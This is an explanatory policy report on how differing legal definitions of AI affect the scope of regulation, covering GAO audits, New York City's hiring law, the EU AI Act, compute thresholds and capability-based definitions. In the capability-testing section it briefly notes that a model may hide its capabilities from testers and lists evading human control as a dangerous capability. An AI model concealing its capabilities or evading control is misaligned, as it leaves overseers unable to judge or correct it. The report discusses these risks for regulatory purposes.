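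The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a similar pattern. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing stage of development. Two included software that the agencies later decided wasn't AI.

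The clearest sign that a definition can change the count of AI uses comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit, reports that officials called the definition of AI a moving target because government-wide guidance had used different versions. The guidance for 2023 told agencies to list every regression model, however simple, and the guidance for 2024 did not. A tax-scoring formula could therefore leave the inventory even if its software stayed the same. The EU has a similar problem with credit scorecards. GAO doesn't count how many uses entered or left the inventory for this reason. The total grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but the changing definition can't have been the main reason, because the IRS started 84 of the 126 uses during roughly that period.

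The serious omissions at the IRS had other causes. The agency left out the biometric software that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials didn't know the contractor was using AI. Criminal investigators left out several tools for gathering online evidence. They said the 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial products, but that is a complaint about a vague exemption, not about the meaning of "AI". GAO also found that officials didn't realise the rules covered contracted tools, and that the IRS had suspended its quality reviews after staff cuts.

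The explanation is less clear at the Small Business Administration. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, officials there believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI to report, even though the agency had acknowledged using AI to detect loan fraud. They may have misunderstood the definition or not looked. A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, records that the agency didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026. Officials couldn't say why it had taken so long, and cited missing records and staff turnover.

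### New York City's two attempts

New York City provides the strongest evidence that a dispute over definitions can do damage by itself. Lawrence and colleagues recount that the city's task force on automated decision systems fractured in large part because its members couldn't agree on what such a system was. No other jurisdiction was involved and the task force had no duties to enforce, so the trouble came from the vagueness of a single term.

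The city's later law on hiring software, Local Law 144, had a different problem. Since July 2023 it has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results. The auditor compares a tool's selection rate for each race and sex with the rate for the group it selects most often. The law defines the technology broadly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) quotes it as covering any computational process derived from machine learning, "statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", so a regression qualifies.

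Yet employers published only 19 audits in the first six months, a count that the paper takes from a study by Groves and colleagues. That is very few for a city with so many employers, although the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers should have published one. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgment, and an employer can always claim that a recruiter made the real decision. The weak point is therefore a condition attached to the definition, and nobody outside the company checks whether it is met. Replacing the law's list of techniques with the OECD's wording would probably not have produced any more audits, and might have excluded some statistical tools.

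*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists problems that employers who did comply had with data requirements, the demographic groups covered, the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data, but it doesn't list the definition. This is only weak evidence that the definition works. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits, and an audit company mostly meets employers who have already accepted that the law applies to them.

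### Who is responsible, the model's maker or the app's?

Definitions can also affect who is responsible for a harm, because the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers from system providers without clearly separating models from systems. Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture. The user interface, the operator's standing instructions and any connected database would be part of the system.

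Sun and colleagues' case studies show courts and regulators managing without such a boundary. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the language model, which another company had made. The court looked at what the developers had added, including altered instructions and safety settings, and concluded that they had shaped the chatbot to produce explicit conversations. Sun and colleagues say their definitions would have led to the same result. The definitions would have made the reasoning tidier, but the court reached its verdict without them, under ordinary criminal law.

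The case of Clearview AI looks more like a conflict between jurisdictions. The US company matches photographs of faces against a database of billions of images, and it argued that its matching algorithm was separate from the data. A US settlement restricted access to the database but not to the algorithm, so Clearview could still sell the algorithm in most of the country. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the numerical face profiles in the database as personal biometric data, and Clearview can't operate there. But Sun and colleagues concede that differences in privacy law were the main reason for these outcomes. Even with a shared definition of "AI model", regulators could still have disagreed about whether a company may collect images of people's faces without asking them.

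The boundary could matter more under the AI Act. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission has issued guidelines on when this happens, but they don't clearly define a model. Under Sun and colleagues' proposal, training the model further counts as changing it, but attaching a searchable library of documents does not. Without such a rule, two companies could both carry out the same duties, or each could assume that the other was doing so. This vagueness is within a single jurisdiction, and the evidence that it causes harm is so far a plausible argument rather than a documented failure.

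### What fragmentation costs

The largest claims of harm concern the cost of complying with many sets of rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Montreal research centre CEIMIA with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, argues that AI rules have become so fragmented that firms don't know which ones to follow. Inconsistent definitions are part of its argument. It cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which found that US governors' executive orders on AI don't define it consistently. Thirteen states had such orders by January 2025, but the orders mainly concern the states' own use of AI, so the inconsistency affects private firms mostly when they sell to state governments. The report also draws lessons from other industries, one of which is to agree on definitions and measurements early, and one of its case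 studies is the effort to standardise the term "nanomaterial".

*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (2025), a shorter article by the same authors, credits APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, with finding that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11–44% a year. That estimate covers whole frameworks and doesn't separate the effect of definitions from that of duties. The article's example of a costly conflict is a healthcare algorithm that satisfies the EU's data rules but might violate US state laws on biometric data or need a security review before export to China. (The article describes the state laws as permitting broader data collection, which would make them hard to violate.) These obstacles are all duties, and the algorithm could face them even if it counted as AI in all three places.

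To estimate the harm done by differing definitions, researchers would have to hold the duties fixed and count the products whose legal status changes with the wording. Comparing the same four programs under several laws suggests that these are mostly statistical and rule-based products, not the chatbots that dominate the debate. A firm can also cap its costs by treating a doubtful product as AI everywhere, though it may then pay to meet some duties it doesn't have. That could be expensive for a lender whose credit scorecard might be high-risk in the EU, but cheap for almost everyone else.

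Trade associations complain that AI laws are too broad and too fragmented. BSA, which represents business software companies, has recommended the OECD definition to lawmakers. Colorado's 2024 Act used nearly that definition, but the US Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association still opposed the Act's breadth. Some of those three groups may dislike the OECD's wording too, but Colorado's replacement law cut the duties while covering more kinds of decision-making software, which suggests that the duties were the larger part of the dispute. On fragmentation, CCIA's *State Legislation*, a page from a technology trade association, reports that virtually every state introduced an AI bill in 2025. Companies would have to follow every bill that passed, even if all of them used the same definition.

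Some firms want Congress to solve this through preemption, or overriding state law with federal law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". This would remove duties under state law, but the remaining state laws, such as those on hiring or on a state's own software, could still define AI differently.

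Preemption on these terms would also create a new dispute over definitions. If a state required safety filters on chatbots, a judge would have to decide whether the law targeted the development of a model or the operation of a system. Sun and colleagues would generally count a filter as part of the system, so by their definition the state law might survive. A developer that sells the model and its filters as one product would have a strong reason to argue that the filters are part of the model.

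## Choosing how to set a law's scope

A legislature can set the scope of an AI law in four main ways. It can copy a definition that other laws already use, name the uses or risks it wants to regulate, set a threshold for computing power or capability, or write no general definition of AI. Many laws combine these. The EU's AI Act, for example, borrows the OECD's wording, lists high-risk uses and adds a computing threshold for the largest models.

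### Sharing one definition

The case for common wording is practical. A company that sells in five countries could assess its product once, regulators could compare incident reports, and a court could learn from rulings elsewhere. Drafters already copy one another a lot, but Cavello and colleagues found that they often reuse a definition wholesale for a law with quite different aims, and can leave out the companion terms that limited the original.

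That loss matters because laws with different purposes need different breadth. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes two trade-offs. Drafters can define AI by comparing it with human intelligence, which is vague but stays relevant as technology changes, or by describing what it does in technical terms, which is more precise but can quickly become outdated. They must also decide whether to cover only complex systems, such as large neural networks, or to include simple algorithms. A narrow law is easier to enforce and obey, but it can miss serious harm. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams in Britain, regulators used an algorithm to calculate grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Its statistical methods were decades old, yet it raised the same worries about bias as a modern system,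 and senior officials resigned over it. O'Shaughnessy therefore advises regulators to start with a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target a harm that only complex algorithms cause.

Weitzel doubts that any definition can be exact and asks whether covering too much or too little would do more harm. A law on autonomous weapons should err towards covering too much, because the worst outcome is a developer who designs a weapon to avoid the rules. A telemarketing law should err towards covering too little, since a few extra nuisance calls are a smaller problem than compliance costs for every maker of a mobile app. Weitzel applies similar reasoning to vagueness, favouring broad terms in a new field, where regulators need room to adapt, and detailed terms in a settled one.

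This objection to a shared definition is weaker than it seems, because the weapons law and the telemarketing law could both start from the same broad definition, and the telemarketing law could then use companion terms to cover less. Companion terms can only narrow a definition, so a shared one has to be broad enough for the law with the widest scope, which fits O'Shaughnessy's advice.

The broader a shared definition is, the less it settles, and most of the differences between laws move into related terms that each legislature still defines for itself. The same wording can also be interpreted differently. The OECD and the European Commission, for example, have disagreed about chess programs. To remove that kind of difference, governments would have to share guidance as well as wording.

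### Defining by use or risk

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised to cover the EU's 2021 proposal), Schuett argues that legislators shouldn't use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Schuett's argument is based on six requirements for a legal definition. A definition should not be over-inclusive (catching software the law has no reason to regulate) or under-inclusive (missing software the law should regulate). It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable (people can apply it with the information they usually have) and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

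Most requirements for a law's scope come from higher law. EU legislation must be proportionate, so its scope can't be broader than necessary, and people must be able to find out what their obligations are. US courts can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.

Schuett then compares definitions of AI with three alternatives: naming a technique (such as reinforcement learning), a use (such as facial recognition), or a capability (such as moving physical objects).

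| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett assigned the scores and acknowledges that they are subjective. Defining scope by use scores best, but every option fails on under-inclusiveness. Schuett recommends combining elements, such as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). This reduces over-inclusiveness but worsens under-inclusiveness, because each added element gives developers another way to avoid the law. A police force could avoid the example law by using a face-matching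 system that learned from unlabelled pictures.

Schuett also thought the EU's 2021 proposal already worked this way. The term "AI" was an "empty shell" because annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined what the law covered. The EU later deleted the annex of techniques, so the general definition now has to determine which techniques the law covers. One result is the uncertainty over credit scorecards.

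In the United States, the main attempt to define scope by use is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make large companies assess how their automated decision systems affect consumers. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The 2022 version covers any software or other process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". It excludes only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, that doesn't influence the outcome. A spreadsheet can qualify, as the drafters intended. B Cavello, who wrote Cavello and colleagues' entry on the bill, argues that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when people use it to make consequential decisions.

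The bill's other terms then narrow its scope to companies above a certain size and to "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, healthcare, education and credit. A bank's credit scorecard is covered whether a computer or a person chose the weights. A weather forecast used to decide when to plant is not covered, because that is not a critical decision. A welfare agency's points table is also excluded, but only because the bill regulates companies.

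One objection to Schuett is that uses and risks need definitions too, and these can also differ or leave loopholes. Weitzel gives the extreme example of marine equipment, which is on the EU's list of high-risk products and which EU law defines by reference to international maritime conventions. Developers whose software isn't used on ships can ignore those conventions. The word "decision", which the bill doesn't define, causes more trouble. Cavello warns that a lawyer could argue that it means a mental process, not an outcome. That could exclude AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user without anybody making a separate decision at each step.

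Laws of this type also differ in how much human involvement takes a system out of scope. California's privacy regulator finalised a rule in September 2025 that covers technology only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A system is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. So California's rule doesn't cover a scorecard that a loan officer properly reviews, but the 2022 bill does, because the score is still a basis for the decision. The California rule encourages genuine review, but it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how much they do. Ben Winters, writing about the 2019 bill for Cavello and colleagues, expected companies to describe their processes as less automated than they are. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness.

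Defining scope by use therefore still leaves disputes, but it replaces a hard question about software with an easier one about an organisation. A regulator can ask a bank how often its loan officers overrule the score, whereas nobody can measure whether a formula "infers". The approach makes differing definitions of AI matter much less for software that makes decisions about people. It helps little with general-purpose models, which have no single use.

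### Setting a threshold for training compute

Several laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the most capable models. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

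California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier models" and set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

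| Law | Threshold | Computation that counts | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic training data | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency |
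| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | The legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | The legislature, after yearly reports from 2029 |

All three states reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. About two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. In symbols:

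compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold but only about a third of the states'. The provider has systemic-risk duties in Europe and no frontier-model duties in California, New York or Illinois, although the model would count as AI under all four laws. If the developer later used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the model would reach the states' threshold.

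Rules for counting computing power can leave gaps even when everyone uses the same threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and a second company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But the Act defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither company qualifies, so the model would have no frontier developer.

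The compute thresholds make definitions of AI matter less, because no plausible definition would exclude a general-purpose model that took 10^26 operations to train. It therefore hardly matters that New York's text defines an AI model in words close to the OECD's, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definition of AI from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The remaining disagreement, over whether to set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, is at least easy to see.

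When New York moved to the common threshold, it made its law easier to comply with alongside California's, but less able to reach small, powerful models. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original Act also covered models that developers made from frontier models by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final version instead follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That definition has no distillation clause.

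Distillation is one of several reasons why training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Weitzel points to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that outperformed several leading models and whose developer reported a training cost of about $5.5 million in December 2024. Less than four months earlier, California's legislature had passed a bill (later vetoed) that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. The reported cost leaves out earlier research, but the model would also have fallen below the EU's compute threshold. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that threshold.

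Developers can also improve a model's results by having it do more computation after a user asks a question, as OpenAI did with its o1 model in 2024. Training compute doesn't include this extra computation. It is also unclear when training ends for a model that keeps learning after release.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26, including ones no longer near the frontier. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and gives it as the reason California requires a yearly review. But the review produces only recommendations, which the legislature may not act on.

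### Testing what a model can do

A law could avoid these problems by regulating dangerous capabilities directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took this approach. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly capable model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

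This definition is much closer to the reason for regulating but harder to apply. A developer knows its computing budget in advance, but it can test for dangerous capabilities only once it has a model. Stan Adams, writing for Cavello and colleagues, adds that a company may test too little, and that a sophisticated model may hide its capabilities. The definition can also be hard to word. Schuett suggests that a future law on human-level AI could cover "recursive self-improvement", defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Taken literally, this wording would also cover a spam filter that keeps learning from its mistakes.

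It is better to use compute to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide which further duties apply. The 2023 order came close to this by pairing its capability definition with reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's version lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, number of users and other factors. This could cover a distilled model or one trained with little compute, if the Commission notices it in time.

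### Giving no general definition

In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of writing a fixed definition. It asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles within their own fields. Its "adaptivity" is broader than the OECD's "adaptiveness" because it includes systems that developers train once and don't change afterwards. The government was concerned that nobody may be able to explain or predict what a trained system does.

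The description imposed no duties by itself, so its vagueness did little harm. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but introduced no bill for them in 2024 or 2025. Parliament has legislated on particular uses instead. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the test is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets safeguards for significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement, a test much like California's. Neither test depends on a definition of AI.

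China has gone further and given each kind of service its own binding rules. Weitzel lists China's regulations on recommendation algorithms (2022) and deep synthesis (2023) as having no definition of AI, but each defines the technology it regulates. The recommendation rules cover algorithms that select, rank, push or generate information for users. The deep synthesis rules cover the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar methods to make text, images, sound or video. The generative AI measures of August 2023 cover services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there.

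These categories overlap, so a video app that ranks clips, swaps users' faces and includes a chatbot must comply with all three sets of rules. Regulators have kept adding more. Labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities followed that December. China has no general AI law, although groups of Chinese scholars have published proposals for one.

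This approach lets regulators act quickly on a specific problem without first deciding what AI is, but they have to draw a new boundary for every new product. Older statistical software does not go unregulated under this approach. China's 2021 law on personal information covers automated decisions based on a person's credit status, among other things, whatever technique the software uses.

A law can go further and not mention AI at all. Nicholas Garcia argues for this in *When Not to Define AI*, the closing essay in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues. AI can make discrimination, deception and unsafe products more common or harder to detect, but those harms are rarely new, so a law can often prohibit the harm itself. Garcia sees the constant trouble with definitions as a sign that "AI" is not a stable category. If terms such as "consequential decision" already largely determine what AI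 laws cover, they may sometimes be enough without a definition of AI.

Technology-neutral wording can still contain assumptions about technology. Garcia's own example is early internet copyright law, which required service providers to remove infringing material when they received a complaint. This rule suited large central platforms but not networks in which users swap files directly, because those networks have no central provider to take the files down.

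Garcia accepts that some laws need to define AI. A duty to tell people they are talking to a machine has to identify the machine, and a duty to report on training has to identify the model. Even a neutral ban on discrimination may depend on such duties, because a loan applicant rejected by a scoring program can't easily challenge a score that nobody told her about. But a law covering automated decision systems could require the lender to disclose the score, whether or not the program counts as AI.
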